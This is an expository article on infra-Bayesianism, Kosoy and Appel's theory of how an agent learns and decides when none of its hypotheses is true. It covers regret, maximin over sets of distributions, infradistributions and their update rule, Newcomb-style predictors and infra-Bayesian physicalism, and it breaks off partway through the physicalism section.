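# Infra-Bayesianism: how a small group developed it and who else has used it

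## The problem the theory addresses: learning when no hypothesis is true

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and choose when none of its hypotheses about the world is true. Ordinary Bayesian theory gives an agent a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be. Infra-Bayesianism gives it a set of distributions and ranks its options by how well each would do under the least favourable distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the theory in August 2020 in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing on AI risk first appears, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which carries research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).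 Posts on both sites receive votes and comments but don't go through formal peer review.

Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He introduced her as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and said she had more than fifteen years of experience in software engineering. By 2026 she was affiliated with the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa and a small laboratory called CORAL. The theory is part of what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, her programme of basing alignment on learning algorithms with proven guarantees. Kosoy and Appel say that she originated almost all the ideas and theorems of 2020, and that Appel filled in the details of the proof sketches and wrote everything up.

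The originators and a few collaborators have done most of the work since, which raises the question of why others stayed away. The possible reasons are ordinary ones: dense writing, unfamiliar notation, and no easy place to start. Diffractor and Kosoy concede some of this in a note they later added to the top of the 2020 introduction, where they call its notation obsolete and send newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. The other question is who outside the group has used the theory's definitions or results rather than only citing them.

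### An agent, its hypotheses and its regret

Infra-Bayesianism builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird facing three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird doesn't know. The bird's *policy* is a rule that takes the history so far and returns an action (or a probability for each action). The *environment* is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation. A Bayesian bird starts with a list of candidate environments, its hypotheses, and a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave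 to the observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

*Regret* measures what ignorance costs. For a policy π in an environment μ, with U the total reward,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

the gap between what the best policy for μ earns on average and what π earns. A bird that knows the levers has no regret. A learning bird has some, because it must waste steps on bad levers to find out that they are bad, but over a long life those steps become a negligible share of the whole. Learning theorists call a class of hypotheses *learnable* if some family of policies drives the regret (with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1) to zero in every environment of the class as the agent becomes more patient. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) sets out the classical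 result: if a countable class is learnable, and the prior gives every member some positive probability, then the policy that does best on average under the prior learns the class too.

Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable even when they contain the true one. Gelb takes an example from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. In one world, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever; in the other world, the directions are swapped. If a policy goes left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so in one of them it is at least one half, however patient the agent is. A mistake the agent can't undo is called a *trap*. Matolcsi regards traps as a large open question because neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what an agent should do where they may exist, and the real world is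 full of them, such as death. Theorists therefore assume there are no traps and prove guarantees for classes in which no short-lived mistake loses much reward, such as levers with fixed odds, or worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

### Confident and wrong

All of this holds only if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, an assumption called *realizability*. Without it, a Bayesian learner can make persistent errors.

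Suppose a learner can make one-dollar bets at even money on either side of a coin. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each head multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. Ten typical flips contain six heads and four tails, so they multiply the odds by 6⁴ × (4/9)⁶, or about ten. After a hundred such flips, the learner favours the 40% hypothesis by about ten billion to one. It bets on tails every time, expecting to gain 20 cents a flip, but loses 20 cents a flip on average. Betting on heads would have gained 20 cents, so its regret grows by 40 cents a flip without end. The losses don't correct the learner because it can only use them to compare one false hypothesis with another.

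The obvious repair is a longer list. If the learner allows every possible bias and starts by treating them all as equally likely, it arrives at Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n flips, the next flip lands heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). This copes with the 60% coin. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* then supplies sequences with which it copes less well. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule settles on one half, which misses the mechanism but isn't a bad summary. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the rule never settles at all. After the four heads it puts 2/3 on another head, and eight tails follow; after those it puts about 65% on tails, and sixteen heads follow. (A gambler who always backed the likelier side would still win about two flips in three here, since the estimate crosses over a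 third of the way into each run. It is the stated probabilities that never become any good.)

Matolcsi shows that low regret under every hypothesis in an agent's class doesn't guarantee low regret outside the class. His agent has two actions, one of which always incurs a higher loss, and its hypotheses include only levers with fixed odds. One possible policy takes the higher-loss action as long as the observations strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the other. A long alternation is very improbable under every hypothesis in the class, so the policy's expected regret is tiny and it counts as an excellent learner. In a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the higher-loss action forever. Matolcsi finds the policy contrived and wonders why training would ever produce it, but he wants provable guarantees, which have to cover contrived cases too.

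### Worlds that contain the learner

Diffractor and Kosoy argue that no list of hypotheses available to an agent in the real world is sure to include the truth. If the environment takes more computation than the learner has, no hypothesis the learner can compute will match it exactly. This is always the case when the environment contains the learner, and perhaps other agents that are more complex still. Matolcsi also mentions a logical obstacle, which is that an agent with a perfect model of itself could consult the model and do the opposite of what it predicts. On Filan's podcast, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they give that claim probability one.

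A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner may not need to run its hypotheses to tell them apart. For example, one candidate function might give the size of a graph's largest group of mutually connected points, and another the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are intractable to compute in general, but a learner that can choose its queries can ask about a graph of n points with every connection present, for which the first function gives n and the second gives 1. The reply under the post accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. It denies that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it makes the case for non-realizability a practical claim rather than a theorem.

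Other agents cause this problem much sooner than the universe does. In Gelb's main example, a predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and asks Bob, a Bayesian, one of them. Bob may decline to bet; if he bets, he wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. He expects to win 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 a round, so he bets. But Omega knows both correct answers and can predict Bob's. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he would get wrong. His average result is therefore 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round. Bob could avoid this loss by adding the hypothesis that the choice of question depends on his answers, so the example doesn't defeat every Bayesian, but it shows how much a Bayesian can lose when one hypothesis is missing and another agent can exploit the gap.

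The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer met the same difficulty in the early 1990s, when they studied players who learn about each other in a repeated game. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true hypothesis some positive probability. If Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class, Alice's best strategy against that class may lie outside it, and by following it she would make Bob's assumption false. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a rich class that contains its own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) built one out of reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and that randomise wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable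 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's version, and claim a general solution. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, know this work and still call the problem open, probably because they ask for a "natural" class, while the strategies of Wyeth and colleagues are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach them but no one ever knows how close it has come.

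Learning theory's standard answer to non-realizability is the *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and promises only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed collection. This works for predicting labels, though it often takes a prohibitive amount of computation. For agents that act, Kosoy and Pathak report, it usually takes an unmanageable amount of data as well. An alternative is to keep the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true but allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

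### Sets of probabilities before 2020

The methods for doing this are old. Economists use the term *Knightian* for uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin: before one tennis match a spectator knows that the players are equally good, and before another she has never heard of either. Asked for the probability that one player will win, she might say one half both times, which would hide the difference in what she knows. From the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed to represent belief by a set of probability distributions, which he called a *credal set*. Kosoy and Pathak use the term for any nonempty closed convex set of distributions, where convex means that the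 set contains every weighted average of its members. Levi included these averages because he saw each as a possible way to settle a conflict between the members. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, built a full statistical theory on such foundations, and a society with its own conferences grew up around the subject. This tradition also had trouble finding readers. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers other than Levi, Henry Kyburg and their students have barely engaged with it.

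A set of distributions doesn't yet tell anyone what to do. The rule that infra-Bayesianism adopts is *maximin*: choose the option whose worst-case expected value over the set is highest,

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{P\in C}\,\mathbb{E}_P[U(a)].$$

(Levi himself favoured a different rule.) Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), illustrates maximin. The urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. If the credal set contains every possible mix, the chance of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning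 is then 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so maximin makes the same choices as those people. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a foundation by proving that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if it held a closed convex set of priors and applied maximin to it. The distinctive axiom is that an agent indifferent between two gambles never considers it worse to hedge by mixing them than to take either one.

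Maximin also avoids the gambler's losses in Gelb's example. Ingrid, who takes Bob's place, agrees that each question has an even chance of "yes", but she has no opinion on how Omega picks between them, so her credal set contains every way of picking. One of these is for Omega to pose a question she will get wrong whenever there is one, so the worst case of betting is negative. Declining is worth zero, so she declines. This guarantees that she loses nothing, but she would also decline if Omega were in fact choosing at random, and would then forgo 5 cents a round.

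Maximin is harder to apply to sequences of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a coin of wholly unknown bias and two bets offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the opposite, so anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5. An agent that applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both, because each has a worst case of −10. If it applies maximin once to the whole plan, it accepts both. Elga concluded in 2010 that beliefs should be single probability distributions. Critics found a decision rule that escapes his argument, which he acknowledged in an erratum. But planning ahead can still lead to different choices than deciding step by step, and a learner that revises its beliefs as it goes has to avoid this inconsistency. Diffractor and Kosoy could find no good way to update a set of environments without creating it, so they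 replaced the credal set with a more general object, the infradistribution, to make such updates possible.

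## From incomplete models to the 2020 posts: the core theory

### Forecasts that capture part of the truth

Three years before the 2020 posts, Kosoy was working on hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, studied a learner that predicts but never acts. After each observation in an endless sequence, the learner gives a probability distribution over everything still to come. Its hypotheses are *incomplete models*, which are convex sets of probability distributions over whole sequences. In her first example, the observations are bits that come in pairs, and the second bit of each pair repeats the first. The model leaves open where the first bit of each pair comes from, which might be a coin, a program far too complex for the learner, or an opponent who reads its forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession would miss the copying, but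 a good forecaster should become nearly certain of the second bit in each pair, even if it never gets better at predicting the first.

Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. For example, a model might require each of three possible readings to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This condition holds for any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

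Kosoy proved that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster learns every true model on the list. More exactly, suppose a listed model contains the true distribution and is restricted to what is still possible after the observations so far. With probability one, the distance between the forecast and that restricted model shrinks to zero. She uses the earth mover's distance, which gives little weight to disagreements about the remote future. Convergence is therefore weaker than in the corresponding Bayesian theorem, but that theorem requires the true distribution itself to be a hypothesis.

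Her proof uses an imaginary betting market in which the forecast sets the prices. A ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs the probability that the forecast gives the event. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who make only bets that are sure to be profitable on average if the model is true. Suppose the next bit is the second of a pair and so will repeat the last one, but the forecast gives this only a 70% chance. A gambler for the copying model buys the ticket for 70 cents and collects a dollar. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, whatever happens. Since each gambler can lose only a limited amount, none can win without limit. The 30-cent gains must therefore eventually stop, which can only happen if the forecast starts to predict the copying. The technique generalises logical induction, an earlier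 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

The theorem shows that such a forecaster exists, but Kosoy didn't consider how much computation it would need, and the forecaster makes no decisions. She later discussed incomplete models in scattered forum posts, which Appel thought worth gathering into one short post. According to Diffractor and Kosoy, the construction didn't work once they went into the details. Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post grew into five months of joint work. They arrived at sets of distributions independently and learned of the literature on imprecise probability afterwards. They consider their main innovations to be the extra data they attach to each distribution, which makes consistent updating possible, and the link to agents that act in an environment.

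### From credal sets to infradistributions

Let f be a payoff, a function that gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The worst-case expected value that maximin assigns to f is called its *lower expectation*. Infra-Bayesianism also takes the worst case over a set, but the set contains *a-measures* (short for affine measures) instead of probability distributions. An a-measure is a pair (λP, b), where P is a probability distribution, λ is a nonnegative scaling factor and b is a nonnegative constant. It assigns f the value λE_P[f] + b. Roughly, λ is the probability of the possibilities the agent is still considering, and b is the payoff it can count on from those it no longer considers. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0.

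An *infradistribution* H is a set of a-measures whose lower expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}_H(f)=\inf_{(\lambda P,\,b)\in H}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[f]+b\big)$$

and which satisfies a few conditions. The set must be nonempty, closed and convex, and there must be a ceiling on the λ of the members that can determine a worst case. It must also be normalised, so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1.

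One further condition is less obvious. Two different sets can give every payoff the same value, since adding an a-measure that never has the lowest value makes no difference. To have one set for each pattern of values, the originators require an infradistribution to contain everything one could add to it without changing a value. (The largest such set also includes pairs whose measure is negative in places. For example, a pair with a measure of −0.2 on one outcome and b = 0.2 still values every payoff at 0 or more, so adding it to an a-measure never lowers a value. Such pairs simplify the proofs and can otherwise be ignored.)

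The set and its valuation then determine each other. Each a-measure's value is a straight-line function of the payoff, so the valuation, which takes the lowest of these values, is concave. A mixture of two payoffs is therefore worth at least the same mixture of their separate values, which is the preference for hedging in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. The valuation is also monotone, since raising a payoff never makes it worth less, and the ceiling on λ limits how steeply it can rise. The originators also proved the converse, that every normalised valuation with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. Collecting every straight-line function that never falls below the valuation recovers the set. This correspondence is a form of Legendre–Fenchel duality. It lets the originators think in terms of sets while proving theorems about functions, which is usually much easier.

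An agent can combine infradistributions in two ways. If it has probabilities for them, it forms a *weighted mixture*, in which the value of a payoff is the weighted average of its separate values. If it has none, it forms a *Knightian mixture*, the union of the sets with the gaps filled in to make it convex, in which the value of a payoff is the lowest of its separate values. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair and another allows any chance of heads. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents under the first and nothing under the second. In an even weighted mixture, bets on heads and on tails are each worth 25 cents, as they would be if the chance of heads could be anything between 1/4 and 3/4. In the Knightian mixture, both bets are worth nothing.

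An infra-Bayesian prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses. The agent can give a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the bits come in matching pairs without assigning probabilities to the ways the first bit of each pair might arise.

### Updating on an observation

The constant b becomes important once the agent observes something. Diffractor and Kosoy motivate it with two environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. It should say "tails" after tails, which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. If it also says "tails" after heads, it earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE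 HEADS. If it says "heads" after heads, it earns 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.25, so the best plan is to say "tails" both times.

Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this the same probability, so conditioning doesn't help the agent work out which one it is in. Either answer would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent now seems to have no reason to prefer "tails", the answer its plan preferred. It no longer counts what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the one-half chance of tails, those earnings average 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these amounts as b, it prefers "tails" again, because "heads" is worth min(0.5 + 0.5, 0 + 0.25) = 0.25 and "tails" is worth min(0 + 0.5, 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.5.

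The general rule works in the same way. Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the payoff it would have received if L had not happened. In every a-measure, the agent keeps the part of the measure that lies inside L, computes what the rest would have earned under g, and adds that amount to b. Write V(f) for the value, before the observation, of a plan that pays f if L happens and g otherwise. The last step is to rescale the result so that a payoff of 0 is again worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1:

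$$\mathbb{E}_{H|L,g}(f)=\frac{V(f)-V(0)}{V(1)-V(0)}.$$

If H consists of a single probability distribution, g cancels out, leaving the ordinary conditional expectation. V(1) − V(0) is then the probability of L.

A reader of *Belief functions and decision theory*, the 2020 post that applies the theory to agents, asked for a worked example of an update. A small example has three outcomes, A1, A0 and B, and a credal set consisting of P = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), Q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and their mixtures. The agent learns that B didn't happen and can bet on either A1 or A0, where a correct bet pays 1. Conditioning P gives A1 and A0 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and conditioning Q gives 0.5 and 0.5. If the agent conditions each distribution separately and then takes the worst case, the bet on A1 is worth 0.5 and the bet on A0 is worth 0.2. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the values of the bets depend on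 what the agent would have received if B had happened.

| | B would have paid 1 | B would have paid 0 |
|---|---|---|
| V(bet on A1) | min(0.4 + 0.5, 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.9 | min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.1 |
| V(bet on A0) | min(0.1 + 0.5, 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.6 | min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1 |
| V(0) | min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 | 0 |
| V(1) | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 |
| Bet on A1 after the update | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 |
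| Bet on A0 after the update | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 |

If the payoff under B would have been 1, P was the worse case for the agent because it makes B less likely, and the updated values are P's conditional probabilities. If the payoff under B would have been 0, Q was the worse case, and the updated values are Q's conditional probabilities.

Suppose B would have paid 0. Before the observation, the agent is indifferent between the two bets, since each has a worst case of 0.1. Conditioning the distributions separately makes it strongly prefer the bet on A1 as soon as it learns that B didn't happen. If a correct bet on A1 pays only 0.9, its worst case in advance is 0.09, so the agent plans to bet on A0. After separate conditioning, the bet on A1 is worth 0.45 and the bet on A0 only 0.2, so the agent drops its plan. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the bets are worth 0.45 and 0.5, so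 it would still bet on A0. This update never changes the order in which V ranks the options, because the updated value is V(f) minus a constant, divided by a positive constant. Separate conditioning sometimes preserves the order, as it does here when B would have paid 1, but not always. *Belief functions and decision theory* extends the result to whole policies, so the agent never disapproves in advance of what its later self will choose.

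In both columns of the table, the update produces an ordinary probability distribution, but it doesn't if B would have paid 0.5. Then V(0) = 0.25, V(1) = 0.6, and a sure payoff of 0.5 has V = 0.5, so its updated value is (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.6 − 0.25), or 5/7. Any credal set would value a sure 0.5 at 0.5. Updating a credal set can therefore give something that isn't a credal set, which is why the theory needs a-measures.

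To stay consistent, the agent must let its beliefs depend on its goals and plans. Two agents with the same prior and the same observations can end up with different beliefs because they would have received different payoffs in outcomes that did not occur. An update can also fail, because it requires dividing by V(1) − V(0), which can be 0. This would have happened if Q had made B certain and the payoff in B had been 0, since every plan would then have had a worst case of 0.

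Bayes' theorem has a counterpart for weighted mixtures of hypotheses. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's V(1) − V(0), where a Bayesian would use the probability of the observation, and then rescales the weights. If nothing the agent can still do makes any difference under a hypothesis, that hypothesis gets a weight of zero.

### Newcomb's problem and other predictors

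An agent's actions affect what it later observes, so its hypotheses have to take its policy into account. A *belief function* assigns to each policy a set of a-measures over histories (sequences of actions and observations). The agent picks the policy whose total reward has the highest lower expectation. One way to get a belief function is to take a set of environments and assign to each policy the distributions it produces by interacting with them. Diffractor and Kosoy regard belief functions as more fundamental than sets of environments because the sets can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 once, and its set contains an environment that always replies 0 and another that always replies 1. Adding an environment that repeats the agent's choice doesn't change the belief function, because whatever the agent chooses, one of the other two would have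 given the same reply.

All the policies here are deterministic. To randomise, an agent has to use a device that is part of the environment, such as a coin, and the theory allows for the device to be biased or for an opponent to read it.

In *Newcomb's problem*, the environment responds to the agent's policy, whereas the environments so far respond only to the agent's actions. A predictor offers the agent a clear box containing $1 and an opaque box. The predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The money is already in place when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking only the opaque one. But if the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the opaque box leave with $100, and agents who take both leave with $1.

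The originators wanted to describe such problems with ordinary environments, so they wrote each possible prediction into its own environment. Here, one environment has a full box and the other has an empty box. Under maximin alone, the agent would take both boxes, because its worst case would then be $1 rather than $0. The originators therefore added a rule that sends the agent to *Nirvana*, a state of infinite reward, if its action ever contradicts the prediction written into its environment.

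| | Full box (prediction: takes one) | Empty box (prediction: takes both) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $100 | Nirvana | $100 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The minimum over environments never falls on Nirvana, so only correct predictions affect the worst case, and the agent takes one box. The agent never receives the infinite reward, which serves only to remove false predictions from the worst case.

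This doesn't work if a false prediction can keep the agent from ever contradicting it. Suppose both boxes are clear, and the predictor puts $100 in the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. A sensible policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. But in one environment, the predictor predicts that the agent would take both boxes either way. The agent then finds the large box empty and takes both, as predicted, so it gets $1 and never reaches Nirvana. Its policy has the same worst case as always taking both boxes. *Belief functions and decision theory* gives several ways around this. One is to give the predictor a small chance of error. The agent will then sometimes see a full box and contradict the prediction, and even a small chance of infinite reward keeps that environment from being the worst case.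 Another is to replace the environments with a belief function that directly specifies what a correct predictor would do with each policy. The post calls a hypothesis *causal* if it comes from a set of environments, and *pseudocausal* if it doesn't include Nirvana but the agent can make it causal by adding Nirvana, as with the opaque box. Perfect prediction with clear boxes requires the broadest kind of hypothesis, which the post calls *acausal*.

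An infinite reward is also mathematically awkward. The originators preferred a version in which Nirvana gives the highest ordinary reward forever, but it covers fewer problems. Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows why. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is there. If she is right 99% of the time, and death is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5, then a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and one of not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. When the predictions are written into environments and Nirvana is worth N, a man who pays gets 0.396 in the environment where the driver predicts payment, and 0.01N in the one where she predicts he won't pay, because he then reaches the city only by her mistake. With N = 100 the worst case is 0.396, the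 correct value. With N = 1 it falls to 0.01, only slightly above the 0.005 for not paying, and Appel warned that other versions of the story would lead to the wrong choice.

At first Nirvana seemed an arbitrary addition. In April 2021 the originators published a derivation of it from the update rule. Suppose an agent has beliefs about entire histories, including its own actions, and evaluates each action by updating on the assumption that it takes that action. Any history in which it does something else is then a contradiction. When a contradiction leaves no a-measures, the lower expectation is the lowest value in an empty set, which by mathematical convention is infinite, or 1 if payoffs can't exceed 1. Contradictory histories therefore receive the highest possible value without any special rule. In a later comment under the introduction, Appel gave this as his main example of how the theory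 had become clearer.

This way of evaluating actions can go wrong if the agent assigns probabilities to its own decision. Suppose going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but there is a one in a thousand chance that a cosmic ray flips the agent's decision and damages it, which is worth 0. The agent is sure that it will decide to go left. Given that belief, it would only end up going right if a ray had struck, so an agent that uses ordinary conditional expectations goes left and confirms its own prediction. An infra-Bayesian agent with the same single distribution values going right at 0.999, because it is almost certain that it won't, and would do so however bad going right was. The agent should instead assign no probabilities to its own decision. It then holds two distributions, one in which it decides on left and one in which it decides on right, each with the same small chance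 of a ray. Left is now worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 and right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005, so the agent goes right because going right is actually better.

Several writers on the forums had already argued for *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that an infra-Bayesian agent facing a single policy-dependent environment chooses exactly as that theory prescribes, and that an agent facing a set of such environments applies maximin across them. The proof assumes that changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next hundred rounds. It rules out a predictor that requires the agent to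 take one box in every future round, because a single change a million rounds away would then empty today's box.

The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with the correct hypothesis about the predictor. The post calls this "cheating, in a sense", and says it would be much more interesting to know whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

### What the posts proved about learning

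In the classical theory, regret compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. Since a belief function Θ doesn't identify the true environment, *Belief functions and decision theory* compares guarantees instead. With U again the total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Theta)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi')}(U)-\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}(U),$$

where both terms are worst cases. The definition of learnability stays the same, with this regret in place of the old one. The post proves that the classical result Matolcsi describes still holds: the optimal policy for a prior that gives every member some positive weight learns any learnable class.

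A policy's value under a weighted mixture is the weighted average of its values under the members, so the best policy for the mixture also has the lowest weighted average regret. The policies that learn the class have a weighted average regret that tends to zero, and the best policy's can't be higher. Regret is never negative and each member has a fixed positive weight, so the best policy's regret under each member must also tend to zero.

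If several hypotheses in a class are true of the world, a patient agent that learns the class in this sense eventually does at least as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing any one of them from the start. It doesn't need to know anything else about the world, and this is the theory's answer to non-realizability. How useful the guarantee is depends on the hypotheses. The hypothesis that anything may happen is trivially learnable but guarantees nothing useful, because every policy has a worst case of zero and so no policy has any regret.

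The theorem doesn't establish which classes are learnable. *Belief functions and decision theory* contains no substantial example of a learnable class, no bound on how fast regret falls, and no runnable algorithm. It leaves further work on learnability, along with game theory and environments with hidden states, to later posts.

The post also proves that some infradistribution makes a policy the best choice whenever no other policy does at least as well in every state. A probability distribution cannot always do this. Suppose there are two possible states of the world and three policies, which earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) in the two states. None of the policies is at least as good as another in both states. Yet no probability distribution over the states makes the third policy best, since one of the other two always averages at least 0.5. Maximin with complete ignorance of the state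 chooses the third policy. The post leaves open the conjecture that an infradistribution can also reproduce a whole ranking of policies, as long as the ranking satisfies a convexity condition.

The originators, signing as Vanessa and Diffractor, collected miscellaneous further results on infradistributions in a follow-up that assumes knowledge of the earlier posts. Their introduction had also listed "unrealizable bandits" as a topic for later posts. These are problems like the bird's three levers, except that the agent knows only part of how each lever behaves.

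## Extensions from 2021 to 2023: physicalism and logic

### An agent inside the world it describes

The agent in the 2020 posts has beliefs about histories of its own actions and observations. This draws a sharp line between the agent and everything else, although a real agent is a physical object that obeys the same laws as its surroundings. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, November 2021) calls an agent that is set apart in this way *Cartesian*. The paper takes up *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs about it.

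The laws of physics don't refer to any particular agent, so a Cartesian agent that believes in them also needs a *bridge rule*, which specifies where in the universe the agent is and how, for example, a quantum state becomes the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel suspect that a bridge rule takes longer to write down than the laws themselves. If so, a prior that favours short hypotheses gives the true one a much lower probability. An ideal predictor would make up for this after a modest number of mistakes, but they argue that practical agents may make many more. For example, an agent guessing an n-digit password needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with n, although each digit adds little to the length of the password's description.

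Bridge rules also give the observer a special status. "All the pixels turn black" is a short description in terms of pixels but a very long one in terms of particles, so a Cartesian agent takes seriously the hypothesis that physics changes when its camera goes black. A towel over the lens would leave it unsure what will happen next. The agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution. Kosoy and Appel think such agents are especially easy to manipulate. A superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate the agent's surroundings in a way that needs only a very short bridge rule. The agent might then become confident that it lives in the simulation and take an irreversible action that benefits the superintelligence.

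### What it means for a computation to run

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent needs beliefs about outputs because it can't run every program. It might believe, for example, that a certain screen will show whatever a certain program outputs, while having no idea what the output is. In symbols, Φ is the set of possible physical states. Γ is the set of *computational universes*, each of which assigns an output to every program on a finite list. A hypothesis Θ is a closed convex set of measures on pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ. (Kosoy and Appel use losses here instead of payoffs, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. Their measures may add up to less than 1, and the missing part counts as no loss.)

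In this theory, a computation runs if something physical depends on its result. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) defines this using the set of computational universes that fit a given physical history. If 7 × 9 has the same value in all of them, the computation has run. If it equals 16 in one and 42 in another, the computation has not run, so nobody in that history has multiplied 7 by 9 on a calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

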